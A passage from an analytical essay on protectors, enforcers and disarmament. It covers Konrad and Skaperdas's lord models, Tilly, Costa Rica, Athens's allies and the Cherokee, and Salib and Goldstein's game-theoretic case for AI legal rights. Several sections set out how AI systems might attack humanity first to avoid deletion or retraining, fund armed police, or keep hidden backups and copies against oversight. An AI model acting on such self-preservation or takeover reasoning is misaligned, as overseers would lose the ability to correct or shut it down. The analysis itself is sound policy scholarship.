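They won't contribute that much voluntarily, because in a group of k members each gets only 1/k of the benefit of his own contribution. He stops contributing when f′(z) = k, which here means z = 1/(4k²). In a group of ten, this is a quarter of one percent of his time, and incomes rise only to 0.27. In a group of a hundred, nearly all of the gain disappears. Self-governing groups therefore stay as small as they can while still able to organize a defense. Even so, Konrad and Skaperdas find that self-governance leaves ordinary people better off than any other arrangement they study. Bandits gain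 as well, because people change occupation until banditry and ordinary work pay the same.

A single lord gets around free riding by hiring guards, and he keeps the whole gain for himself, as the lone ruler in the 2011 paper does. His profit attracts others. Once there are several lords, each also needs warriors to hold his territory against the rest. A lord's income is:

V = qP[p(x + f(G/qP)) − p(x)](1 − x) − (W + G + E)p(x)(1 − x)

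P is the total number of producers, and q is the share of them that the lord controls, which in the simplest case equals his share of all the warriors. He employs W warriors, G guards and E elite troops who keep the guards obedient. Producers spend a fraction x of their time guarding against bandits and the lord. The first term is the tribute he collects, and the second is the wages he pays.

In the example, each producer pays 0.25 in tribute and each soldier costs 0.25 in wages. One guard for every four producers is again enough to end banditry. After paying the guards, a lord keeps 3/16 of a unit per producer, and the lords fight over this surplus. With 1,000 people and 10 elite troops per lord, the model gives the following results.

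| Arrangement | Producers | Bandits | Guards and elite troops | Warriors | Income of an ordinary person | Income of each lord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | – |
| Self-governing groups of ten | 524 | 476 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | – |
| One lord | 791 | 0 | 208 | 0 | 0.25 | 146 |
| Two lords | 602 | 0 | 170 | 226 | 0.25 | 26 |
| Three lords | 553 | 0 | 168 | 276 | 0.25 | 9 |
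| Five lords | 511 | 0 | 178 | 306 | 0.25 | 1.3 |

The number of lords stops growing at five, because a sixth would push every lord's income below a producer's. At that point 484 soldiers live off the producers, compared with 500 bandits in anarchy. Total output is 255 units, compared with 396 under one lord and 250 in anarchy. Competition between lords has used up nearly all the gain from collective protection, a result that Konrad and Skaperdas call a "tragedy of coercion". If lords are better than bandits at taking from producers, output can fall below its level in anarchy.

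The table assumes that a lord who wins more producers also hires guards for them. Konrad and Skaperdas's own formula for this example holds the number of his guards fixed, which makes territory less worth fighting for. Their formula gives 652 producers under two lords. It supports up to 13 lords, but only 501 producers remain at that number, so the gains disappear under either assumption.

Self-governing groups do badly among lords. To stay independent, a group needs as many warriors per producer as the lords have, or three for every eight when there are two lords. Citizens who do their own fighting would spend 37.5% of their time on it. In a group of ten, this leaves each with 0.11, less than half of what a lord's subjects get. Even without free riding, each would have only 0.19. Konrad and Skaperdas found no example in which a self-governing state survives among lords, though they don't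 claim that none exists. They mention the city-states of ancient Greece and late medieval Italy as possible historical exceptions.

The result depends partly on citizens having to fight in person. If they could hire soldiers at the going wage of 0.25, a small state without free riders would leave each citizen about 0.30 when there are two lords, more than they would get under a lord. With five lords it would leave each citizen only 0.24, so even this state would eventually fail.

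In the last chapter's models, a ruler took more because he wanted more. Competition between protectors can also make an enforcer expand, since a lord who hires no warriors loses his producers to lords who do. How strongly this affects a lord with limited wants depends on how much the loser of a fight loses. In the example, lords divide the producers in proportion to their warriors. A lord who wanted an income of only 5 could hold 9% of the producers with about 11 warriors, even if his one rival kept 113. If the stronger side took everything, as in Nozick's first case, he would have to match his rival to keep any producers at all. Similarly, Konrad and Skaperdas find that when fighting is more decisive, so that a few extra warriors win more territory, each lord hires more warriors and fewer people produce anything.

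Whether an AI agent would be more like Nozick's client or a peasant depends largely on whether it can leave its protector. An agent that can move its code and assets to another provider can make protectors compete on price. If its protector controls the hardware it runs on, other protectors may fight over that hardware instead.

### European states as protection rackets

The sociologist Charles Tilly made the historical claim behind models of this kind. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. He argued that governments often fit this definition because they provoke or invent many of the wars from which they protect their subjects, and because their own tax collectors and soldiers can be the largest threat those subjects face.

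In Tilly's account, European rulers mostly built states without meaning to. A lord who wanted to beat his rivals in war needed men and money, so he taxed the people he controlled. To tax them, he had to disarm or buy off local magnates who could resist, and he needed officials to keep accounts and collect the taxes. The tax offices, courts and police forces outlasted the wars. For a long time, a king's men differed little from bandits. Kings commissioned pirates, sometimes recruited outlaws and expected their troops to live by looting. In France, Louis XIII and his minister Richelieu began razing the castles of rebel lords in the 1620s, but the crown needed another half-century to secure its monopoly on force. War also drove the French national debt from 300 million francs in 1595 to about 3 billion, or roughly eighteen years of royal revenue, in 1715.

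This history supports part of Konrad and Skaperdas's model. Rulers did fight each other for taxpayers, and they spent much of the revenue on fighting. But large wars generally left Europe with fewer states, whereas in the model new lords keep arriving until there is hardly any profit left. Rulers who depended on credit also had a reason to encourage trade and the growth of private capital. In the model, what people can produce never grows, so it may exaggerate how much of the gains competition uses up.

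Unlike the model's peasants, European subjects who resisted taxation and conscription hard enough won rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies from their rulers. Tilly contrasts this with twentieth-century states that got their weapons and military training from foreign patrons. Their armies never had to bargain with the population for resources, and they often came to dominate everyone else. He called his argument tentative and gave few illustrations, so it is weak evidence on its own. If he is right, a guard force that depends on its clients' fees has to keep them reasonably willing to pay, while one that an outside government or investor equips can ignore them.

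### Police forces funded by AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein describes how something similar might happen among AI systems. He is answering the objection that AIs could not fight humanity because they have no government. AI workers might first organize strikes, then pool money for research that benefits them all, and later make decisions by online voting. They might also fund police forces to protect ordinary AI systems from rogue humans and rogue AIs. These forces could grow strong enough to resist attacks from small human states that wanted to exploit AI systems. Once protected, AI systems could start taxing one another under threat of force.

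A protection firm could grow into a state without anyone having an expansionist goal. Satiable agents that only wanted to avoid being robbed would have reason to pay for the first police force, and might later be unable to stop paying. Goldstein suggests that AIs could pool funds through cryptocurrency and use cyberattacks to punish those who don't cooperate, which would help with the free riding that keeps Konrad and Skaperdas's groups small. But an organization that can punish anyone who doesn't contribute is already an enforcer, and nothing in this account would restrain it.

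The sketch assumes that the AI systems have their own money and see one another as having common interests. It also assumes that the people who control their hardware let an armed force develop while it is still weak enough to shut down. Goldstein skips the stage that matters most to Nozick and to Konrad and Skaperdas, in which several forces operate in the same area and either merge or fight. He doesn't say how heavy the taxes would be, or whether ordinary AI systems would end up safer or richer than without the police. The passage shows that AI systems could conceivably build a state this way, which is all he needs for his reply. It gives no reason to think that this is likely, or that the agents paying for it would get what they wanted.

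Goldstein's main argument helps explain why the growth of such a force would be dangerous. He uses the *bargaining model of war*, in which two sides either divide a pot of resources peacefully or fight for all of it and destroy some. If the pot is worth 1, a war would destroy 20% of it, and the sides are equally likely to win, then each expects 0.4 from fighting. Both would do better with any deal that gives each of them more than 0.4, so war needs a special explanation.

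One explanation is that the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose a police force and a human state each think they have a 70% chance of winning. After the losses from fighting, each expects war to leave it with 56% of what is at stake, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war of this kind.

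A state may also attack a police force because a growing power can't credibly promise to remain moderate. Suppose the two divide a pot worth 1 now and another later, and the force's chance of winning a war rises from 10% now to 90% later. War destroys a fifth of whatever is left to divide, and the winner keeps the rest. If the state attacks now, it expects 0.72 in each round, or 1.44 in total. If it waits, it can get at most 1 now, even if the force concedes everything, and at most 0.28 later, because the force could then expect 0.72 from fighting. That adds up to no more than 1.28, so the state does better to attack now. If the force's chance rose only to 50%, waiting could bring the state up to 1.6, and peace would be possible.

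Under Nozick's rule, the state would have no right to attack a force merely because it had grown. In the bargaining model, the state may attack anyway, even if the agents who pay for the force have modest goals. The agents could offer to cap the force's size, but a cap would also limit how well it can protect them. Goldstein similarly argues that when AI systems want to improve themselves, any compromise that permits some improvement also permits some shift in power.

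A separate police force might help keep a war between humans and AIs limited. Goldstein argues that wars between humans often stay limited because both sides recognize focal points, such as the line between soldiers and civilians. If every AI system might take part in the fighting, humans would have no AI civilians to spare in return for the safety of their own. He therefore recommends a clear distinction between civilian and military AIs, which a separate police force would help create. It would do less about the location of the hardware, since both kinds of AI may run in data centers inside human cities.

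## States and peoples that relied on a protector

Some states and peoples have given up most of their defenses and relied on a stronger party's promise to protect them. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent. Most of the allies of ancient Athens became its subjects. The Cherokee won their case in the US Supreme Court, and six years later American soldiers drove them off their land.

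### Costa Rica without an army

José Figueres won a civil war in Costa Rica in the spring of 1948 and then ruled by decree. On December 1 he announced the abolition of the army. According to *A Farewell to Arms* (Abarca and Ramírez-Varas, 2025), he had wanted to rebuild the armed forces, but his options were limited because the United States was reluctant to let him buy weapons while he supported the Caribbean Legion, a group of exiles who hoped to overthrow the region's dictators.

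Two days after the announcement, Costa Rica deposited its ratification of the Inter-American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance (the Rio Treaty), the last one needed to bring the treaty into force. Under the treaty, an armed attack on one American state counts as an attack on all of them, and each must help to meet it. In less clear cases, members only have to carry out measures that two thirds of them agree on. Even then, no state has to use armed force without its own consent, as Fenwick (1949) notes in *Application of the Treaty of Rio de Janeiro to the Controversy*.

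On the night of December 10, an armed force from Nicaragua crossed the border and took the town of La Cruz. Its leaders had lost the civil war and had the support of Nicaragua's strongman, Anastasio Somoza. Costa Rica's ambassador in Washington estimated the force at about 800. *Caínes despiadados… Caínes invasores* (Ugalde Quesada, 2020) describes an improvised defense in which veterans of the civil war organized volunteers, university professors patrolled the capital, and the Caribbean Legion agreed to contribute 470 men and its stock of about 600 rifles. When asked for arms, the United States replied that it had no surplus to sell but would license exports, according to a note on a telegram from its ambassador in San José (Davis, 1948).

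Costa Rica also appealed to the Organization of American States (OAS), whose council sent investigators. On December 24 the council told both governments to stop fighting. It faulted Nicaragua for letting the invasion be organized on its soil and Costa Rica for harboring the Legion. Military observers followed, and the two countries signed a treaty of friendship in February 1949.

People disagree about how much this helped. Figueres said in 1983 that the treaty had worked both in 1948 and in a later invasion, and Abarca and Ramírez-Varas think Costa Rica could not have deflected the invasions without it. Ugalde Quesada points out that the invaders attacked again after the council's order. She gives more weight to the lack of support they found inside the country and to public anger over the killing of six Red Cross volunteers, though she thinks the complaint to the OAS weakened Somoza's support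 for them. Her account seems more convincing for 1948, since the guarantors sent no troops and the defenders did all the fighting. Still, the defenders could manage 800 men only as long as Nicaragua didn't send its whole army, and the treaty may have helped prevent that.

During the crisis, Costa Rica's ambassador in Washington warned that an unenforced treaty would be a deceptive invitation for peaceful peoples to disarm. The ambassador said Costa Rica would then have to prepare for war and urge other democracies to do the same. Costa Rica thus told its guarantors that its disarmament depended on whether they enforced the treaty.

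The guarantors did more in the next crisis. In July 1954, the United States warned Costa Rica's neighbors that it would meet its treaty obligations if anyone attacked, and in November it arranged to send six interceptor aircraft to Panama. An unarmed client can have a reason to enlarge a conflict until its protector can no longer ignore it. *Possible Attempt to Overthrow Figueres Government in Costa Rica* (Sparks, 1954), a memorandum to the US secretary of state, also reports that Figueres threatened to force the OAS to act by declaring war on Nicaragua as soon as an uprising broke out.

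About 500 attackers invaded Costa Rica again in January 1955, and the government asked to buy four American fighter planes. The OAS first sent investigators and observation aircraft. Time's *Costa Rica* reported that after a rebel plane bombed the town of Liberia, the OAS council voted to ask the United States to sell the fighters. The price was one dollar each, according to the Oregon Daily Emerald's *Costa Rica Buys US Planes for $1* (1955), and Costa Rica was already asking for more effective help. The invasion failed within weeks, but volunteers again did the fighting on the ground.

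The American ambassador, Woodward, had supported the request partly because of the example it would set. His *Telegram From the Ambassador in Costa Rica* argued that if small nations could borrow arms in an emergency, they would be less likely to buy expensive weapons "which they can misuse". However, The Spectator's *Costa Rica* (1955) pointed out that a year earlier the United States had openly wanted forces from Honduras to invade Guatemala. Costa Rica paid the United States no tribute, but its safety probably depended on having a government that Washington found acceptable.

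### What Costa Rica gained

Abarca and Ramírez-Varas estimate the economic effect using the *synthetic control* method. They build an artificial Costa Rica as a weighted average of other Latin American countries from a pool of 14. They choose the weights so that the average resembles the real country between 1920 and 1949 in measures such as school enrollment, car ownership and agriculture's share of output. Other Central American countries receive more than 80% of the weight, and Chile and Uruguay receive the rest.

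From 1950 to 2010, income per person grew by 2.28% a year in the real Costa Rica and by 1.46% in the artificial one, a gap that makes income about 62% higher after sixty years. Four other ways of building the comparison give gaps between 0.51 and 0.89 percentage points, the smallest of which would make income about 35% higher. When Abarca and Ramírez-Varas apply the method to countries that kept their armies, none shows a similar sustained gain.

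The estimate covers everything that changed in Costa Rica around 1949, not just the abolition of the army. The new constitution weakened the presidency, and later governments greatly expanded schools, health care and electricity. Education rose from an average of 15% of government spending before 1950 to almost 35% in 1969. Security had averaged 10% in the 1940s, so eliminating it would have paid for only half of that increase in education's share. Several Central American countries also had long civil wars later in the century, so part of the gap may reflect the neighbors' losses. The wars can't explain the whole gap, because it opened in the 1950s, before most of them.

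Abarca and Ramírez-Varas think that abolishing the army mattered mainly because it took away the usual instrument of a coup. The government's enemies wanted to overthrow it but had to go to Somoza for the means to do so. An army can threaten the state that pays for it, a danger missing from simple models in which arms only protect their owner. An AI agent would have the same reason to disarm only if its defenses could turn against it, for example if it relied on copies or subordinate agents whose goals might drift from its own.

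Costa Rica gave up much of its capacity for war, but it kept armed police and could raise volunteers within days. Truthdig's *The Persistent Myth of Costa Rica's Demilitarization* argues that the police kept a military character, shaped by US-sponsored counterinsurgency programs.

### Allies who paid for the Athenian fleet

In 478 BC, Athens became the leader of the Delian League, an alliance of Greek cities against Persia. Athens decided which allies would supply ships and which would pay, and first set the payments at a total of 460 talents of silver a year. Over time, most allies that had supplied ships switched to paying.

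Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, blames Athens's allies for their own inability to resist it. They disliked serving far from home, so they sent money instead. Athens used the money to enlarge its own navy, and allies that revolted lacked the equipment and experience to fight. Athens had meanwhile become a harsher leader, especially in collecting what the allies owed.

Paying a protector to hold the weapons does more lasting damage to a client's position than disarming does. Suppose Athens has 100 ships and ten allies have 10 each, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the ships in the battle. An ally that revolts alone has a 9% chance, and all ten together have even odds. If the allies scrapped their ships, they could return to even odds by building new ones. But if each ally gave up its ships and paid for 10 more Athenian ones, Athens would have 200, and the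 allies would have only a one in three chance even if they rebuilt their entire fleet before Athens attacked.

An enforcer can become an expanding power because its clients disarm, as well as through greed or competition with rival protectors. Athens could expand partly because its clients, by disarming, had removed the main risk of doing so. Even a protector that started with modest aims may find that, once its clients have disarmed, it can raise their payments, punish late payers or use their money for its own wars with little danger to itself.

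A protector that has made its clients resentful may keep control of them out of fear. Thucydides has Athenian envoys tell the Spartans that giving up the empire had become unsafe, because any ally that left would join Sparta.

Having its own fleet was not enough to keep an ally independent of Athens. Blackman's *The Athenian Navy and Allied Naval Contributions in the Pentecontaetia* identifies Lesbos, Chios and Samos as certain early suppliers of ships, and Thasos as a very probable one. Thasos revolted around 465 BC in a dispute over a mine and trading posts. It lost at sea, surrendered in the third year of a siege, and had to give up its ships, its walls and the mine. Samos revolted in 440 and, in Thucydides's judgment, came close to taking control of the sea from Athens, but it surrendered after nine months. A revolt on Lesbos failed in 427. Chios broke away in 412, after Athens had lost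 a huge fleet in Sicily.

These islands faced a navy that the paying allies had helped to build. When one client hands its means of defense to a shared protector, it also weakens the clients that keep theirs, and no single client has much reason to consider this. The effect depends on how much of the total force the clients hold. Costa Rica's abolition of its army hardly changed what the United States could do, because the United States was already far stronger and received no payment for its protection. A guardian system that collected fees or computing power from thousands of AI agents would be more like Athens.

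Thucydides wrote decades after most of these events and gives the argument about money and ships in a few lines. His account shows how the mechanism could work, but not how much of the empire's growth came from the allies' payments and how much from the ambition of the Athenians, who might have found other funds.

### A right without an enforcer

The Cherokee, a Native American people of the southern Appalachians, relied on treaties with the United States. In the Treaty of Holston of 1791, they placed themselves under the protection of the United States "and of no other sovereign whosoever", and the United States guaranteed the land they had not ceded. They also promised not to make treaties with foreign powers or individual states, so they could not lawfully seek another protector. In 1814, Cherokee warriors fought beside the American general Andrew Jackson against a hostile faction of the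 neighboring Creek. After Spain handed over Florida in 1821, there was no rival power nearby that might have supported the Cherokee, and the United States had less need of them as allies.

Georgia wanted Cherokee land. From 1828 it passed laws that extended its authority over Cherokee territory and annulled Cherokee law. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830 with President Jackson's support. The Cherokee government chose lawsuits over war. In 1831 the Supreme Court refused to hear its suit against Georgia, on the ground that the Cherokee were a "domestic dependent nation" rather than a foreign state.

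The issue returned to the Court through Samuel Worcester, an American missionary whom Georgia had sentenced to four years of hard labor for living on Cherokee land without a state license. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory and overturned his conviction. The Cherokee obtained this ruling on their own rights only through another person's criminal case. AI agents that cannot sue could similarly depend on humans whose cases happen to raise questions about the agents' rights.

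Georgia ignored the ruling. It held Worcester until its governor pardoned him in January 1833, and gave Cherokee land to its citizens by lottery. The Court had no troops, and Jackson took no steps to make Georgia comply. In 1835, a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty that gave up the homeland. The elected Cherokee leadership rejected it, but the US Senate approved it by a single vote. In 1838, federal soldiers and state militia rounded up most of the roughly 16,000 Cherokee who remained. By a common estimate, about 4,000 died in the camps and on the journey west.

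The federal government was strong enough to restrain a state. In December 1832, after South Carolina declared it would not obey federal tariffs, Jackson threatened to use the army, and Congress authorized him to do so. The tariff dispute challenged his own authority, whereas protecting the Cherokee would have meant opposing many of his supporters, who wanted Cherokee land. The Cherokee were like the people outside the court in Myerson's model because they could not vote, and most voters did not take the broken treaty as a sign that their own property would be taken next.

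Keeping the peace did not clearly leave the Cherokee worse off than fighting would have. The Seminole of Florida fought removal from 1835 to 1842. About 1,500 American soldiers died, many from disease, but the army still removed all but a few hundred Seminole. The Cherokee had little chance against the United States whatever they did, and staying peaceful did not make them safe.

### Whether allies spend less on arms

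Case histories like these don't show whether protection usually reduces armament. Political scientists have studied military budgets to find out, with mixed results. DiGiuseppe and Poast (2018), in *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, argue that the results differ because some allies are more reliable than others. Democratic leaders find it harder to break a defense pact, partly because they would have to get around their own laws and institutions, so a state with a democratic ally can more safely cut its own forces.

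They test this on 5,889 observations, each covering one country in one year between 1950 and 2001. Their model predicts a country's military spending from its spending the year before, the size of its economy, its political system, its rivals' spending, any current wars and its alliances. Defense pacts in general have no detectable effect, but a pact with a democracy is associated with about 5% lower spending in the same year. Because each budget builds on the last, the gap grows, and they estimate that after twenty years spending is 39% lower than in a state with no alliance.

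That last figure is probably too high. The model holds constant a score for peacetime military coordination, but every state without a defense pact scores 0 and every state with one scores at least 1. An unallied state that gains an ally therefore also gets a higher score, which goes with higher spending. If we combine the effects of the alliance and the score, a state with a democratic ally and no peacetime coordination spends about 3% less than an unallied state at first and about 22% less after twenty years. If the alliance provides for joint troop deployments or bases, the state spends about 2% more at first.

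There is stronger evidence that military spending varies with the kind of ally. With the same level of coordination, states with democratic allies spend about 8% less than states with non-democratic ones. Part of this gap may come from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, whose members had high military budgets that Moscow influenced or even controlled. An enforcer may have its own reasons to want its clients armed.

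Cause and effect could also run the other way, since states that spend little may look for democratic allies. DiGiuseppe and Poast find signs of this, but when they estimate spending and alliance membership together, having a democratic ally is still associated with lower spending. In the text, they report a reduction of about 4%, though the coefficient in their results implies about 6%.

Later research also suggests that credibility matters, but the effect of coordination is less clear. *Alliance Participation, Treaty Depth, and Military Spending* (Alley 2021) found that between 1816 and 2007, smaller alliance members tended to spend less on their militaries after joining alliances with extensive formal military cooperation, and often spent more after joining shallow ones. DiGiuseppe and Poast's coordination score has the opposite association with spending. The two studies measure cooperation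 differently and cover different periods, so it is hard to tell whether practical cooperation reassures an ally enough to disarm or commits it to paying for more forces.

Many protectors don't want their allies to spend less on defense. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* traces American complaints that allies spend too little back to the Eisenhower administration. Athens gained when its allies disarmed because they paid it to take over their defense. An ally that cuts its military budget without paying its protector leaves the protector with higher costs and perhaps a reason to withdraw.

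### From states to AI agents

The budget figures fit the idea that credible protection reduces defensive accumulation, but they show a partial reduction at most. Hardly any protected state has abolished its army, as Costa Rica did. The data also can't separate satiable states from expansionist ones, because a government that keeps its army after gaining an ally may want to conquer another state or may only doubt that the ally will defend it.

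Relying on a protector looks safer than it is because a state that disarms and then disappears has no more yearly budgets to record, so it drops out of the data. Conquest was also unusually rare between 1950 and 2001, which made cutting defenses less dangerous than in most earlier periods. Costa Rica is famous because it survived, but its guarantors never had to defeat a full-scale invasion. The Cherokee and the Athenian allies are famous because relying on a protector went badly for them. Since the outcomes made these cases famous, counting successes and failures among them is a poor way to estimate how often protection works.

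Disarming also carries different risks for software than for states. Costa Rica had time to raise volunteers while the OAS deliberated for two weeks, and Thasos held out into the third year of its siege. An attacker with access to an AI agent's hardware might delete or copy it in seconds, before any protector could respond. But an agent with spare computing power might rebuild its defenses much faster than a city could build ships and train rowers. Disarming would then put the agent at less risk, but it would also reassure its neighbors less, since they would know how quickly it could rearm.

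Which of these cases applies to an AI agent may depend on who controls its hardware. The Cherokee could not take their land with them, but they could see Georgia's laws and the soldiers coming. An agent running on its protector's machines might have no warning, and the protector could remove its means of defense without asking it to disarm.

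## Human courts as protector: private law rights for AI

Under present law, an AI agent owns neither the machine it runs on nor itself. Its maker owns it and may copy, alter or delete it at will, and courts and police will back the owner against anyone who interferes. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this arrangement makes a catastrophic conflict between humans and AI systems likely. They propose to give AIs the private law rights (contract, property and the right to sue) that companies already have. (Some lawmakers want the opposite: a Utah bill bars state officials from granting an AI any form of legal personhood, according to *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*.)

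Salib and Goldstein propose private law rights for AIs to protect humans, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs can suffer. But courts that enforced those rights would also protect the AIs, which makes the proposal a test of whether a legal order can replace self-defense.

### Why both sides attack

The argument concerns AIs that have goals humans don't share, can reason about what humans will do, and might win a conflict with humanity but can't be sure of it. A company that owns such an AI wants all of its labor. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company has a strong reason to delete or retrain the AI. An AI that foresees this has a reason to disable the company first, along with anyone who would come to the company's aid, which may mean all of humanity. Whoever strikes also has a reason to make the damage permanent,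 so that the other side can't strike back.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. Humans can attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Attacking gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does (1,000 instead of 0, or 5,000 instead of 3,000), so both attack and each gets 1,000, when each could have had 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It rests on the assumptions that a successful attacker gains resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that striking first is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce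 other games. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help. An AI that already expects deletion has nothing left to lose.

### A promise not to delete

An obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted or retrained, while still letting their owners work them around the clock. In Salib and Goldstein's version of the game, an AI that obeys its exploiters then gets a payoff of 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by rebelling, and the humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But this peace would end if the humans stopped exploiting the AI and left it alone, because the AI could then gain by attacking them.

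Salib and Goldstein object that this peace is fragile. If a surprise attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient. Humans then keep less than 3,000, so they would rather leave the AI alone, in which case it attacks. However, this shows only that no peaceful outcome is perfectly stable. If humans give the AI 1,001, both sides choose at random in the game's only equilibrium, and the AI attacks about one time in 500, compared with every time without the right.

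Their other objection is stronger. Whatever humans grant the AI comes out of their own share, so they always have a reason to take it back. If the AI is growing more powerful, they also have a reason to attack while they still can. An AI that expects this will attack first, which returns the game to its starting point. The Cherokee relied on a similar guarantee for their land, from a government whose voters wanted that land.

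### Many small bargains

Salib and Goldstein's solution starts from an ordinary sale. An honest exchange gives the buyer and the seller a payoff of 3 each. Without enforceable contracts, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with 0. Each side does better by cheating, so no sale takes place and each gets 1. If a court can make the cheater pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so both sides keep their word.

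Salib and Goldstein admit that a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be too large for any court to enforce. If either side broke it, there might be no court left to hear the case and nobody left to bring it. The promises of Hobbes's sovereign to his subjects are similarly unenforceable. Human courts can act as a third party in an AI's dispute with one company, but not in its dispute with humanity.

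Courts can, however, enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. At present, an AI's customer can refuse to pay, and its owner can confiscate whatever it earns. The AI would need property rights to keep its earnings. It would also need the right to sue for harm, because otherwise its customers could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein point to early modern Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of its victims, including many wealthy merchants of Jewish descent.

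Each trade is worth 3 to each side, while an attack is worth 5,000 but can happen only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than an attack is worth.

| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI keeps trading | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein leave out *discounting*, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones. They write that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed, but that holds only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth a fraction δ (delta) of the one before it, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the last, the whole series is worth only 3,000, so attack remains the better choice however many trades are made. A side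 that trades every day can discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer peace, but one that trades every week can discount it by only about 3%. The same limits apply to the risk that trade will end for another reason, such as humans no longer having anything the AI wants.

The model also assumes that an attacker forfeits what it earned from earlier trades. In a worked example with three rounds, each trade brings 4 and attacking a partner brings 10. A player who trades three times gets 12, while one who trades twice and then attacks loses the 8 it has earned and finishes with 10. If it kept the 8, it would finish with 18 and would always attack in the last round. Its partner would expect this and attack sooner. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end. Peace therefore always depends on the trade that each side still expects, and a long record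 of honest dealing isn't enough to maintain it.

As evidence that trade promotes peace, they cite a survey that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings concern humans, who can all expect to need other people, so they are weak evidence about an AI that might one day need nothing from people.

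### Whether the law makes a difference

The game with trade is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides trade and one in which both attack, and each side wants to do whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade is the natural choice because it pays so much more. How much more it has to pay depends on how suspicious the two sides are. If trade is worth V in total, the AI does better to trade as long as it thinks the chance of a human attack is below:

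(V − 5,000)/(V − 4,000)

The AI will tolerate an 83% chance of being attacked if V is 10,000, and a 50% chance if V is 6,000. At 5,001, where trade just becomes better than attacking, a one-in-a-thousand chance of being attacked is enough to make the AI attack first.

A skeptic could say that the law has no effect on whether humans and AIs trade or fight, because that depends only on whether trade benefits them. Realist scholars similarly think that states obey international law only when it suits them.

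Salib and Goldstein reply that companies, judges and police do act within the law. A judge won't go against the written law to enforce an AI's contract on game-theoretic grounds, and a company won't give its obsolete models bank accounts. They add that even if law couldn't change the payoffs, it could serve as a focal point by showing each side what the other intends. They would therefore grant the rights as soon as AIs can benefit from using them, while humans could still exploit the AIs, because giving up the profit from exploitation is better evidence of good intentions than a promise.

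The second reply is more persuasive, but the protection it describes is weak, because a focal point lasts only as long as people expect it to. Salib and Goldstein argue that early rights carry little danger because humans could withdraw them. If some AIs tried to seize power, humans would unite against them, and the rights "would not likely stand in the way". This may reassure human readers, but it means a satiable AI could lose its protection because of something a different AI did, which gives it a reason to arm early.

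They don't firmly predict whether AIs also need the vote to keep their property safe. Foreign companies and noncitizens can't vote in most elections, yet few governments tax them into ruin, because that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. This is Olson's argument about the stationary bandit, and like his, it no longer holds when seizing property is worth more than continuing to deal with its owner. Georgia, for example, wanted the Cherokee's land more than anything they could have offered in trade. An AI's property is similarly at risk if its hardware becomes worth more than its future work.

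### What the AIs would give up

Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs three rights. AIs would have no right to improve themselves, because an AI that grew much stronger might no longer need to keep the peace, and humans who expected this might strike first. They would have no right to copy themselves without oversight, because the copies could soon outnumber humans and act together. They would have no comprehensive right to privacy, because two sides that misjudge each other's strength are more likely to fight. The law could also forbid AIs from investing in weapons or political influence.

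In effect, an AI would get protection in return for limits on its growth. An expansionist AI would give up a lot in this trade. A satiable AI would give up less, since it doesn't need to grow. But the limits would also rule out its easiest defenses, because keeping backups in several places is a form of copying and concealing their location requires privacy.

An AI without backups couldn't sue over its own deletion, just as nobody would be left to enforce a contract against destroying humanity. When a person dies through someone else's fault, the family can sue. An AI would need someone to fill that role, such as a trustee who holds a sealed copy and can sue on its behalf. A single registered backup would give the AI much of the safety of many hidden ones without letting it multiply.

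*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving an AI ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the computing resources it needs to exist. The right would be inalienable, like a human's right to bodily integrity, so presumably the AI couldn't sell itself and its creditors couldn't seize it. This right would cover nearly everything a satiable AI wants. With private law rights alone, an AI could earn those things but could also lose them through a bad contract.

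### An AI that needs 600

In Salib and Goldstein's game, the AI always gains from having more. To see what changes for a satiable AI, suppose it needs 600 units and has no use for more. We can read the payoff of 5,000 for a surprise attack as a five-in-six chance of winning all 6,000 units in the world, and the payoff of 1,000 for mutual attack as a one-in-six chance.

| | If humans attack | If humans leave it alone |
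|---|---|---|
| Expansionist AI attacks | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Expansionist AI ignores humans | 0 | 3,000 |
| Satiable AI attacks | 100 | 500 |
| Satiable AI ignores humans | 0 | 600 |

The satiable AI gains nothing by attacking peaceful humans, because it would risk losing the 600 units it needs and could gain only units it has no use for. It attacks only if it thinks humans are more likely than not to attack first.

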